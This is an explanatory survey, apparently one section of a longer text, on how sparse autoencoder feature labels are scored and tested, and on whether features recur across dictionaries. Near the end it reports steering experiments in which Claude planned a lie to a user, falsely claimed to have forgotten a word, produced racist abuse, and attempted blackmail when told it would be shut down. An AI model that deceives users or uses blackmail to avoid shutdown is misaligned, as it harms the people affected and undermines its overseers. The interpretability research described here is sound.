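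Using equal numbers of active and inactive passages also makes the label look better than it is. In the example, the feature is active in nine of the 12 accepted passages, or 75%. Suppose instead that it is active in one passage in a thousand, as a rare feature might be. Among a million passages, the judge would accept 900 of the 1,000 active ones and about 300,000 of the 999,000 inactive ones. The feature would be active in only 0.3% of the accepted passages. If the judge applies the label correctly, the feature's specificity is 90% in both cases, but its sensitivity falls from 75% to 0.3%.

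Fuzzing tests whether the label identifies the right tokens. The judge sees passages with tokens marked, correctly in some passages and wrongly in others, and decides which passages are marked correctly.

A label can do well on one test and badly on the other. For example, a feature might be active on "the" only in physics texts, but be labeled just "the word 'the'". The label scores high in fuzzing because the judge can reject any passage in which another word is marked. It scores low in detection because nearly every English passage contains "the", so the judge accepts almost all of them. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using both tests.

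They also tried two other scores. Embedding scoring turns the label and each passage into vectors and checks whether the label's vector is closer to those of the active passages. Surprisal scoring measures whether the label makes the text of active passages easier for a language model to predict. The table gives their cost estimates, based on 100 passages per feature, and each score's rank correlation with human ratings of 81 labels.

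| Method | What the score tests | Cost per 100,000 features | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Activation on each token | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Detection | Whether a passage activates the feature | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | Whether the marked tokens are the right ones | $676 | 0.69 |
| Embedding | Similarity between label and passage | About $50 | 0.32 |
| Surprisal | Whether the label helps predict the passage | Not given | 0.34 |

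The first three costs assume Llama 3.1 70B as the judge. The cheaper form of simulation predicts all activations at once, but it needs probabilities that providers of the leading closed models do not share. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, predicting one token at a time would cost about $219,000, compared with $5,500 for detection.

Detection and fuzzing still depend on which inactive passages the researchers choose. Random passages are mostly easy to reject, so the broad label "the word 'stop'" can pass detection for the same reason it can pass simulation. Paulo and colleagues say that the choice of inactive passages still needs improvement.

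In a related method, a model grades how well the label fits the text. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate passages that activated a feature on a scale from 0, if the label was irrelevant, to 3, if it cleanly described the text. They used a model because simple rules can identify Arabic script or DNA sequences but not abstract subjects. The ratings cover only passages in which the feature is active, so they measure specificity but not sensitivity. They also chose the first four features they rated, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, because these had straightforward meanings.

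### Labels based on effects

All the methods so far compare a label with the text that activates the feature. But a feature's role may lie in what it makes the model do next. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron active on full stops. It might prepare the model to begin the next word with a capital letter or help count sentences, and the activating text would look the same in both cases.

Bricken and colleagues tested whether labels could predict a feature's effects on the output. In their one-layer model, they could estimate from the weights how much each feature raises or lowers the probability of every next token. For each feature, they took 50 tokens that it strongly promotes and 50 random ones, and asked Claude which would plausibly follow, given the label. Claude's answers were 74% accurate on average for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

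This is evidence that the labels describe more than the input. The test is not fully independent, though, because Claude had seen each feature's ten most promoted tokens when it wrote the label. Bricken and colleagues left those ten out of the test, but the other tokens were often similar. For example, the tokens most promoted by a feature that responds to DNA sequences are all combinations of the letters for nucleotides.

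Paulo and colleagues wrote some labels from features' effects on the model's output. They describe a feature in a late layer of Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation. It tends to be active where such a word is likely to come next, but those places have no obvious property in common. To describe them, the labeller would have to work out what the model had computed from the preceding text, which is much harder than noticing that the generated words concern reputation.

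To score these labels, Paulo and colleagues generate text from the same prompts with and without steering the feature. A scorer model reads each text and calculates how probable the label is as a description:

score = average log p(label | steered text) − average log p(label | ordinary text)

If steering doubles the probability of the label, the score is ln 2, or about 0.69. A strong enough intervention could make almost any feature look interpretable, for example by forcing the model to repeat one word. The researchers therefore compare features only at the same strength, which they measure by how much the intervention changes the model's next-token probabilities.

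Labels for trained features scored higher than labels for features of a randomly initialised SAE and labels assigned at random. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, so some features that seem uninterpretable from their inputs may have a simple effect on the output. The relationship was weak, so this probably explains only some of the low fuzzing scores.

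### Comparing features with neurons and other directions

Bricken and colleagues regarded human judgement as the most trustworthy measure they had. One of the researchers rated features and neurons without knowing which were which. He formed an interpretation from examples across the activation range and from the promoted tokens, then gave points for:

- his confidence in the interpretation (0 to 3)
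- how well the activating tokens fitted it (0 to 5)
- how well the promoted tokens fitted it (0 to 3), with one possible extra point if the tokens that did not fit had clearly weaker effects
- how specific it was (0 to 3)

The maximum was 14, because the extra point was available only when some promoted tokens did not fit. He rated 412 activation intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not form any hypothesis about it. The median feature interval scored 12. The team considered features scoring above 8 quite interpretable, though they call this threshold very subjective. Ratings were lower for weaker activations, so some features may have been less clean than they appeared from their strongest examples.

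The difference between 0 and 12 is very large, but one person on the research team gave all the ratings, and the rubric gives points for confidence as well as accuracy. The automated test, with 540 predictions per feature, covered many more features, and Claude also predicted activations significantly better for features than for neurons. That result needs a further control, because features from a version of the model with shuffled weights had an even higher median score on the same test.

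Neurons are a weak baseline if they are polysemantic, so Cunningham and colleagues compared SAE features with other directions in the residual stream: principal components, random directions, individual entries of the activation vector, and directions found by independent component analysis (ICA). ICA searches for directions along which the distribution of activations is least like a bell curve. This suits sparse concepts, which are absent from most inputs and strongly present in a few.

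When 150 directions from each method were scored by simulation, SAE features had the highest average score in the early layers, and ICA was the best of the alternatives. By layer 4 of the small model, the SAE was only about as good as ICA, and in the final layer it was barely better than any of the alternatives. Single entries of the residual stream scored no better than random directions, as one would expect if those entries are not meaningful on their own.

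The fall in later layers may mean SAEs work less well there, or it may reflect a weakness of the test, since features near the output are often easier to describe by their effects, which GPT-4 was not shown. Paulo and colleagues used detection and fuzzing on larger models and found lower scores in the earliest layers and roughly constant scores after that. This makes a general decline with depth less likely, although the two studies used different models, SAEs and scoring methods.

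Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether the SAE's advantage came from including strongly activating fragments in the scoring. When they scored the labels on random fragments only, all methods did much worse, but SAE features still did better than the others, especially in early layers. Scores varied widely between features. The first five features in one dictionary, listed without selection, scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The label with the negative score was "actions performed by a subject or object", which would fit a lot of text.

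Paulo and colleagues tested whether features score higher than neurons only because they are active less often. Counting only the most active neurons on each token made the neurons more interpretable, but SAE features still scored much higher. Larger dictionaries also scored higher than smaller ones.

### Errors in model-written labels

A high score does not guarantee that a label is correct. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They checked whether each neuron was active on all inputs that refer to the labelled concept and on no others, then intervened on the neurons to test whether the model uses them to process that concept. Even the labels in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind described.

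The error rates may not apply to SAE features, because they were measured on neurons, many of which were probably polysemantic. But simulation on a few strongly activating and random passages can miss both kinds of error for features as well as neurons.

Scores also vary with choices unrelated to the feature. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored about 250 features per experiment in two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They changed one choice at a time: the collection of texts, the random draw of examples, the model that wrote the labels, or the wording of the labels. They also compared three types or sizes of SAE for each model. Together, the four choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the choice of SAE did. The choice of SAE accounted for at most 11%, for detection on Apertus-8B, where the collection of texts accounted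 for 50%.

To measure the consistency of individual scores, they calculated the share of the variation that comes from stable differences between features:

reliability = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

A reliability of 1 would mean that every feature keeps the same score when the conditions change. With a new random draw of examples, reliability was about 0 for simulation and at most 0.18 for detection. When the researchers changed only the wording of the labels, intending to keep their meaning the same, reliability for the two models was 0.82 and 0.93 with detection but only 0.24 and 0.27 with fuzzing.

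This complicates the case for fuzzing, which agreed best with human ratings in Paulo and colleagues' study. Those ratings covered 81 labels under one set of conditions, so they do not show whether the same features would score well under others.

Some of the inconsistency is probably sampling error. If a judge's true accuracy for a label is 0.8, a test on 20 passages has a standard error of about 0.09, so two features with true accuracies of 0.8 and 0.85 can easily be ranked in the wrong order. With 200 passages, the standard error falls to about 0.03. Korznikov and colleagues used 20 passages per neuron for the scores reported earlier, while Paulo and colleagues used 200 per feature when they compared ways of writing labels. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which replaces free-form labels with a structured language, used 100.

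Averages over many features are much steadier than scores for single features. On Pythia-160M, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of texts, including encyclopedia articles and computer code. But the ten highest-scoring features on one random draw overlapped with the ten highest on another about as much as chance would predict. The same was true for simulation. A large gap in average scores, such as the one between SAE features and neurons, is therefore more credible than a small gap between two types of SAE. A researcher who picks a single feature because of its high score needs to retest it on new examples.

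## Testing whether one feature means what its label says

Automated scores are too noisy to establish what a particular feature means, so researchers who want to rely on a single feature test it more closely. Bricken and colleagues did this for four features of their one-layer model. These respond to Arabic script, Hebrew script, DNA sequences and base64, a way of writing binary data with letters, digits and two symbols. For each feature, they measured specificity and sensitivity, intervened to see how the output changed, and checked that the feature was not just a copy of one neuron. They chose these four because a short program can recognise each kind of text. Most concepts are harder to define, such as their example of text about fantasy games.

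### Specificity

The Arabic-script feature is active on Arabic, Farsi, Urdu and possibly other languages written in that script. To test it, Bricken and colleagues needed a way of recognising the script that did not depend on the SAE. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, keeps Arabic characters in blocks of their own, so the team could build a detector from the characters alone. For a string s, it estimates

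score = log [ P(s | Arabic script) / P(s) ]

The score is positive when s is more common in Arabic-script text than in the training data as a whole.

Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, about 620 times the base rate. The share rises with the strength of the activation, from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% when its activation is above 5. Even 25% is nearly 200 times the base rate. Most of the weakest activations are still on other tokens, but these errors matter less because a weak activation has a small effect on the output of a one-layer model.

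Bricken and colleagues put more weight on specificity than on sensitivity because specificity is the better test for polysemanticity. A neuron that responds to both Korean text and academic citations might be active on nearly every Korean token, and so have high sensitivity, but its specificity would be low because many of its activations would have nothing to do with Korean.

### Sensitivity

The figure of 620 leaves sensitivity open. By the definition of conditional probability,

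P(Arabic | active) / P(Arabic) = P(active | Arabic) / P(active)

so the feature is also about 620 times as likely to be active on an Arabic-script token as on an average one. If it were active on 0.1% of all tokens, it would be active on about 62% of the Arabic-script ones. If it were active on 0.01% of all tokens, that would fall to about 6%, with the same specificity.

To account for both specificity and sensitivity, Bricken and colleagues calculated the correlation between the feature's activation and the detector's output over 40 million tokens, and found it was 0.74. For two rare yes-or-no signals, the correlation is roughly √(specificity × sensitivity), so 0.74 would correspond to a sensitivity of about 0.68. This estimate is rough because the feature's activations also vary in strength.

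Other features are active on some of the Arabic text that the main feature misses. In a random sample of text, the main feature was inactive on five occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", and another feature specific to Arabic script was active in exactly those places. The tokenizer also splits many Arabic characters into two tokens. The main feature is typically active only on the second token, and yet another feature is active on the first. The dictionary therefore represents Arabic script with several features, and someone who monitored only the main one would miss part of the text.

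An imprecise detector can also lower the correlation. The base64 feature scored only 0.38, although its activating examples are quite specific to base64. Its detector accepts random-looking strings of base64 characters, including hexadecimal numbers, which use only the digits and the letters A to F. The dictionary has a separate feature for hexadecimal. By the same rough formula, even a perfect base64 feature would score 0.38 if only one in seven of the strings the detector accepts were really base64.

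The DNA detector, by contrast, is too strict. It accepts only unbroken strings of A, T, C and G, so it rejects "TGG AGT" because of the space. When the team read a sample of tokens on which the feature and the detector disagreed, the feature had correctly indicated DNA in all but two cases. The feature's correlation of 0.8 with the detector therefore probably understates how well it tracks DNA.

### Effect on the output

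An SAE learns only from activation vectors, so a feature could reflect a pattern in the data that the model never uses. Ablation and steering test for this. If the feature's activation is f, its direction is d and the chosen value is c, researchers replace the activation vector x with

x + (c − f)d

For ablation, c is zero. The rest of the vector stays the same, including the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

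When Bricken and colleagues ablated the Arabic-script feature throughout a passage, the model gave lower probabilities to the Arabic-script tokens that came next. The only tokens it predicted better were punctuation marks that other scripts also use, such as the full stop. The effects were larger where the feature had been more active.

For the opposite test, they gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, separated by commas, and held the feature at its highest observed activation. The model then generated text that matched the feature's label instead of continuing the count. Nothing in the prompt was in Arabic script, so the change must have come from the feature.

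In larger models, the most active features are often not the ones that most affect the answer. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They ablated each active feature separately and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany". The five features with the largest effects had the labels Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and Los Angeles Lakers. The Lakers feature ranked 70th by activation and the California feature 97th. Three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effects.

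When the correct completion was the team's biggest rival instead, the California and Los Angeles features had little effect, as one would expect if they had helped the model work out the state. Templeton and colleagues call this a somewhat cherry-picked example. On some other prompts, the features found by ablation were mostly tied to the wording of the prompt or to the output, with no interesting intermediate steps.

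### Comparison with single neurons

If a single neuron matched the Arabic-script feature, nobody would have needed to train an SAE to find it. To check for such a neuron, Bricken and colleagues first looked at the 20 examples that most strongly activate each neuron. Only one neuron had any Arabic script in its top 20. The script appeared in just one of that neuron's examples, and 18 of the others were in English.

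They then examined the feature's direction, which assigns a weight to each of the 512 neurons. The three largest weights are negative, and 27 neurons have weights with a magnitude of at least 0.1. The feature could still have been a sharpened version of one neuron if these weights mostly cancelled out, so the team also searched for the neuron whose activations correlate most closely with the feature's. That neuron responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic script accounts for only a small fraction of its activity. This fits the superposition hypothesis, since text is seldom in two languages at once.

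Templeton and colleagues repeated the comparison on Claude 3 Sonnet. They compared a random sample of features from the 1-million-feature dictionary with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of the sampled features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3.

### Testing features for abstract concepts

No simple program can recognise every reference to the Golden Gate Bridge or every mistake in a piece of code. For these concepts, Templeton and colleagues replaced the detector with Claude 3 Opus, which rated about 1,000 activations of each feature on the 0-to-3 scale described earlier. For all four features rated, the strongest activations agreed closely with the labels, and agreement fell as activations weakened.

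The strongest activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature are almost all references to the bridge. The feature is also weakly active on similar bridges, other San Francisco landmarks and monuments elsewhere. Templeton and colleagues suggest that the model might use weak activations for related ideas, or to represent less confidence that the bridge is the subject. They also suggest that the feature's direction might overlap with others, the SAE might have separated the concepts imperfectly, or the label might be slightly wrong. The ratings are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

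To test the feature's effect, the team held it at ten times its highest observed activation, and Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. They had written the label using only text in which the feature was active, so this behaviour, which fits the label, is independent evidence for it.

They tested the code-error feature more systematically, by ruling out narrower and broader labels. They first noticed the feature because it was active on a Python function in which someone had misspelt the variable "right" as "rihgt". It was also active on the same mistake in C and Scheme, so it was not specific to Python, but it was inactive when the misspelling appeared in English walking directions, which ruled out a general detector of typing errors. Nor was it limited to misspellings, since it was active on code that divided by zero and on code that asked for a message to be repeated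 −1 times. They concluded that it represents a broad range of errors in code, though they suspect that many other features represent errors too.

They then steered the feature in both directions:

- When they gave the model correct code and held the feature at three times its maximum, the model produced an error message for a mistake that was not there.
- When they gave it the misspelt function and set the feature to −5 times its maximum, the model gave the result that the function would have returned without the mistake.
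- When they added a marker for a new line of code to the end of that second prompt, the model rewrote the function with the spelling corrected.

Templeton and colleagues warn that the last result depends on details of the prompt. The first two results are stronger evidence because the label predicts both of these opposite changes. A feature that merely disrupted the model might produce false error messages, but it would be unlikely to make the model treat faulty code as correct.

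### From text to images

Claude 3 Sonnet can process images, but Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on activation vectors from text alone. Many features were nevertheless active on relevant images. The team looked for features active on a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge and excluded any that were also active on a picture of Taylor Swift, because some features are active on images regardless of what they show. The strongest remaining feature was the one they had already identified from text about the bridge.

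Some features for more abstract concepts behaved similarly. A feature for backdoors in software, which give an attacker secret access, was also active on pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a concealed USB drive. A feature for insecure code was active on pictures of people getting past security measures.

These results make it less likely that the features respond only to particular words. They also suggest that the model represents some concepts along the same direction in both text and images. However, the team selected these examples and did not measure how often a feature with a good label fails to respond to a matching image.

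### Measuring sensitivity without a detector

Researchers can measure specificity using only passages on which the feature is active, but to measure sensitivity they need a representative sample of passages containing the concept, including those the feature misses. If a language model writes the sample, it may favour obvious examples. The label can also be too broad. If a feature responded to every suspension bridge in the data but to no other bridges, labelling it "bridges" would make its sensitivity appear low.

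Templeton and colleagues made only a basic check of the Golden Gate Bridge feature across languages. They took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Korean, Russian and Greek, and removed any English in parentheses. In every language they tested, the feature had the highest average activation of all features. But these sentences refer to the bridge about as clearly as any text could.

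Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a preliminary attempt to use more representative text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated, from 0 to 10, how relevant each of four concepts was to each of 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens. The researchers could then check how often the corresponding feature was active on the relevant snippets. Claude only has to recognise a concept, not invent examples in realistic proportions. However, rare concepts need very large samples, and even 160,000 snippets contained too few references to the Golden Gate Bridge. The other three features did not match their loose labels perfectly, and there was some evidence that several features together covered each broad topic.

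In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested features without using their labels. For each feature, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 short passages that activate it, including the ten strongest examples, and asked for ten new texts with the same properties. The feature's sensitivity score is the share of the new texts that activate it. When they also gave the model an automated label, the new texts were less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

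They applied this method to 10,000 features from an SAE with about a million features, part of Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's earlier collection for the Gemma 2 models. They could score only 2,061, because the rest were active too rarely or became inactive when the passages were shortened to about 20 tokens. Most of the 2,061 had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth.

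Chance explains few of these cases, even though ten texts is a small sample. If a feature's true sensitivity were 0.9 and the texts were independent, it would be active on five or fewer of them about once in 600 tests. That would give about two such features among 1,347.

The new texts might also have been poor imitations. To check this, human raters compared texts with a feature's activating examples without knowing where each text came from. They judged 79% of the generated texts that failed to activate the feature to be indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it. So in most cases, the feature failed to activate on text that people considered equally suitable.

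Larger dictionaries had lower sensitivity, with averages of 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with about a million. One likely cause is feature absorption, yet sensitivity also fell with size in Matryoshka SAEs, which are meant to reduce absorption. At a given size, SAEs with a higher L0 had somewhat higher sensitivity.

Even these averages may overstate how well features work in practice. Tian and colleagues excluded rare features and features that depend on long contexts, and their new texts resemble examples that already activate the feature. A feature for harmful requests could score 1 on this test and still fail to activate on a kind of harmful request absent from its 15 examples.

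### Similar labels, different effects

Two features can have the same label but different roles in the model. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two transcoder features that are both active on "green" and promote green-related tokens. Both are also active when a user asks for the colour of grass in one word. Suppressing one changes the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other changes nothing.

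The researchers found the difference by looking at the later features that each one influences. The feature with no effect on the grass question connects mainly to features for the numerical codes that web pages use for colours. When they suppressed this feature and asked for the code for green, the model gave the code for blue. The feature did affect the model's answers, but only to a kind of question that its label gave no reason to try.

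To see whether labels could predict such differences, the researchers assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which changed the answer to a given prompt when suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely each was to be the one that changed the answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.457 using the strongest activating examples. Adding the tokens that each feature promotes improved the score only to 0.446, and adding the later features that it influences improved it to 0.355. The groups are few and deliberately difficult, but they show that activating examples may reveal little about a feature's effect on a particular prompt.

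### Steering outside the normal range

Conversely, steering can produce an effect that the feature never has in ordinary use. Holding a feature at ten times its maximum makes its contribution to the activation vector ten times as large as any in the sample. A negative setting is even further from normal, because the ReLU prevents the activation from falling below zero. Later layers then receive vectors unlike any they processed in training, so the output may partly reflect their response to extreme inputs. Bricken and colleagues stayed closer to the normal range by using the highest activation they had observed, but they applied it in a context where the feature would otherwise have been inactive.

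Setting a feature related to hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum activation made Claude 3 Sonnet alternate between racist abuse and condemning itself for writing it. Templeton and colleagues point out that this does not mean the model would produce such text in normal operation, since they had forced it to do something its training strongly discouraged. Ablation is better for finding out what a feature contributes on a particular input, because it only removes activation that was already there.

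### Concepts and attitudes

Templeton and colleagues also found features related to deception. When they raised a feature for secrecy to five times its maximum, Claude used its scratchpad, where it writes out its reasoning, to plan a lie to the user. In another test, they asked Claude to forget a word, and it claimed it had, though it cannot do this. When they raised a feature for internal conflict to twice its maximum, Claude repeated the word and explained that it could not forget information.

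These experiments show that the features can affect whether the output is truthful, but not that Claude is deceiving anyone whenever a deception feature is active. The same feature could be active because Claude is summarising a novel about a con artist. Templeton and colleagues distinguish between knowing about lies, being able to lie, and actually lying. Similarly, features related to dangerous AI were active when users asked Claude about itself, but Claude might use them to explain that its developers trained it to be harmless.

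In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers explains that a list of active concepts does not show which proposition a model is representing. For example, the concepts *kill* and *humans* can be part of either "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even if researchers knew the proposition, they would still need to know the model's attitude to it. "There will be a war" could be a prediction, a goal, or an assumption made for the sake of argument.

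Chalmers notes that philosophers usually explain what an internal state represents by the information it carries, by how the system uses it, or by both. Activation tests provide evidence of what information a feature carries, and steering provides evidence of how the model uses it. If a feature passes both kinds of test, there is good reason to think it represents a concept, but not necessarily a belief or a goal. Chalmers adds that some features may not represent concepts. A feature that is active when the model flatters a user might reflect a tendency to flatter, since a person can be sycophantic without thinking about sycophancy.

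He accepts that some features might correspond to whole propositions, or to attitudes such as uncertainty, but he considers it impossible for every proposition to have its own feature. Researchers would also need to find out how the model combines concepts. They could add probes, which are small classifiers trained on activation vectors, to detect which concepts belong together. Feng and colleagues have done this for simple facts, such as which person lives in which country.

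Anthropic examined a related distinction in 2026 using several features labelled as being about desperation. In the test scenario, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and has the means to blackmail the person responsible. Without steering, Claude Haiku 4.5 generally identified the scenario as a test and refused to take part. Strengthening one of the features, but not the others, made it attempt blackmail. The features' activating examples looked much the same, but the one that led to blackmail connected to later features about acting on desperation, while the others connected to features about discussing it.

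## Whether different dictionaries find the same features

A feature can pass all of these tests and still be missing from another dictionary trained on the same activations. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique (no other set would do equally well), complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). If SAEs find canonical units, a dictionary lists the model's own parts; otherwise it is one convenient description among several.

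### Matching features in separate models

Bricken and colleagues found early evidence that features are real units. They trained two one-layer transformers from different random seeds, which gave the models different initial weights, so a given neuron in one had no reason to match the same neuron in the other. They then trained a dictionary for each model and looked for features that were active on the same tokens. The activations of the Arabic-script feature and its counterpart in the other model had a correlation of 0.91. The correlation was 0.92 for the DNA features and 0.85 for the base64 features.

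Bricken and colleagues did not commit to a view on whether models are really composed of features, but they took these matches as a sign that features exist beyond a single model. These kinds of text are unusually easy to recognise, though, so the matches provide little evidence about the thousands of less distinctive features.

### Feature splitting

Dictionaries of different sizes don't contain the same features. In Bricken and colleagues' experiments, a single base64 feature in a small dictionary became three in a larger one, a change known as feature splitting. One of the three was for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII text. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a similar case in Gemma Scope, where one feature responds to tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and another to those starting with a capital "L". They don't consider this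 a problem in itself, because both features are easy to identify.

If splitting were the only difference, a large dictionary would be a more detailed version of a small one. Leask and colleagues tested this with a method they call stitching, in which they add features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If an added feature lowers the reconstruction error, it carries information the smaller dictionary lacked. If it raises the error, the smaller dictionary already represented that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

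They used eight dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two for Gemma 2 2B. Testing every combination would have taken too much computation, so for GPT-2 they counted a feature as new if its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller dictionary. By this measure, 657 of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary were new compared with the smallest. One of them is active on the phrase "make sure". When it was active, the smaller dictionary's squared error rose from 2.70 to 3.29. The larger dictionary's error rose only from 2.23 to 2.52, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete, not just less detailed.

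Some of the other features resembled *several* features in the smaller dictionary, which is the opposite of splitting. Leask and colleagues use three colours and three shapes to illustrate why this might happen. A dictionary with six features can represent each colour and shape separately, but a blue square needs two active features. A dictionary with nine features can have one for every combination, so a blue square needs only one. The larger dictionary is sparser, although it contains no additional information.

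To look for such combinations, they trained a second SAE on the directions of a 49,152-feature dictionary instead of on activation vectors. This "meta-SAE" has 2,304 meta-features, about four of which are active for each direction. It breaks down a feature for Albert Einstein into meta-features for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. To test these breakdowns, they gave GPT-4o-mini the labels of a feature's active meta-features and asked it to pick the feature from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

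The meta-features also closely resembled the features of an ordinary dictionary of similar size. This is good evidence that many features in large dictionaries are not atomic. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the Einstein feature may also contain something specific to Einstein beyond these broader concepts.

### Feature absorption

Feature absorption is harder to notice because the general feature still looks correct. Chanin and colleagues studied a feature in a Gemma 2 2B dictionary that appears to detect tokens starting with S. It detects them fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it is inactive on "short". A feature for the word "short" is active instead, and its direction includes part of the "starts with S" direction.

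Counting active features shows why training favours this. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and "short" as two perpendicular directions of length 1, s and w. The activation vector for "short" is then s + w. At least two dictionaries can reconstruct it exactly:

- If the dictionary's directions are s and w, both features are active at 1, and the L1 penalty is 2λ.
- If its directions are s and (s + w)/√2, only the second feature is active, at √2, and the penalty is about 1.41λ.

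On other words starting with S, both dictionaries use s in the same way. The dictionary with absorption therefore has a lower loss and reconstructs the vectors just as well. The encoder can keep the general feature off for "short" by using weights s − w, which give a projection of 1 when only s is present and 0 for "short". A TopK SAE has no L1 penalty, but absorption still frees one of its k places for another feature.

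Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in an SAE with four features, trained on data with four known concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then made a specific concept, present in 5% of inputs, occur only together with a general one, present in 25%. The SAE learned absorption, which averages 0.25 active features per input for these two concepts, whereas separate features would average 0.30.

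To check that the language model used the absorbed direction, the researchers prompted Gemma to give the first letter of "short". Ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the answer. When they removed the "starts with S" direction from that feature and repeated the test, the effect disappeared.

Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of published ones, and was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with a lower L0. The measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the general feature is completely inactive and one specific feature accounts for most of the effect. First letters are convenient to study because the correct answer is always known. For a concept such as deception, researchers can't easily list the cases a feature should cover, so such gaps would be much harder to find.

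### Different random seeds

Even dictionaries of the same size, trained on the same activations, can differ. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one MLP of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the seed. They paired each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by direction gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

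By this definition, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their features. For dictionaries with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. Shared features had higher automated interpretability scores on average, but some unmatched features had clear meanings. One unmatched feature responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label had a detection score of 0.87, yet its similarity to the feature it was paired with in the other dictionary was 0.10.

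Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features each on GPT-2's residual stream. On average, a feature had a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. This does not contradict Paulo and Belrose's 42%, because the 2026 study used a different model, a smaller dictionary and a looser criterion, which compared only the features' directions, not their encoder weights.

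About half of the features reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and a tenth in at most 5%. The results depended on the type of SAE:

| SAE type | L0 | Explained variance | Features in at least 95% of runs | Features in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |

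HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of k. The ReLU SAE was the most consistent but reconstructed the activations least accurately. Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU SAEs more consistent than TopK ones. The share of rarely recurring features in the TopK SAEs fell with more training, but levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

The features that rarely recur (the unstable ones) also matter less individually. They are active less often, and their labels tend to describe fragments of words, punctuation or capital letters. Gerasimov and colleagues compared removing stable features with removing four times as many unstable ones, to compensate for the unstable ones being active less often. Removing the unstable features still worsened the reconstruction much less.

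Together, however, the unstable features from one run span almost the same part of the activation space as those from another, so they aren't just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the SAE finds the same region each time but divides it up differently. If several concepts lie in one plane, for example, many sets of directions in that plane may reconstruct the activations about equally well, and the seed determines which set the SAE learns. They reproduced this effect with artificial data but don't claim that it explains every unstable feature.

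They also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Very few features recurred in every run, although some of their labels still had high detection scores. The recurring features in the trained model therefore reflect something GPT-2 learned, not only patterns in the text. This is stronger evidence that features are real units than the three matches between one-layer models, but it applies only to the part of each dictionary that recurs.

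### Features with more than one dimension

Comparing directions one by one makes sense only if each concept has a single direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, argue that some concepts need several dimensions. They call a representation irreducible if no rotation or shift separates it into parts that vary independently or parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might be separable into independent parts, and breeds of dog into parts that never occur together, but days of the week arranged in a circle can't be separated in either way.

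Two perpendicular directions would be enough to describe the plane of the circle, but most points on the circle would need both. An SAE can use fewer active features by learning a separate direction for each day, but then no single feature represents the order of the days.

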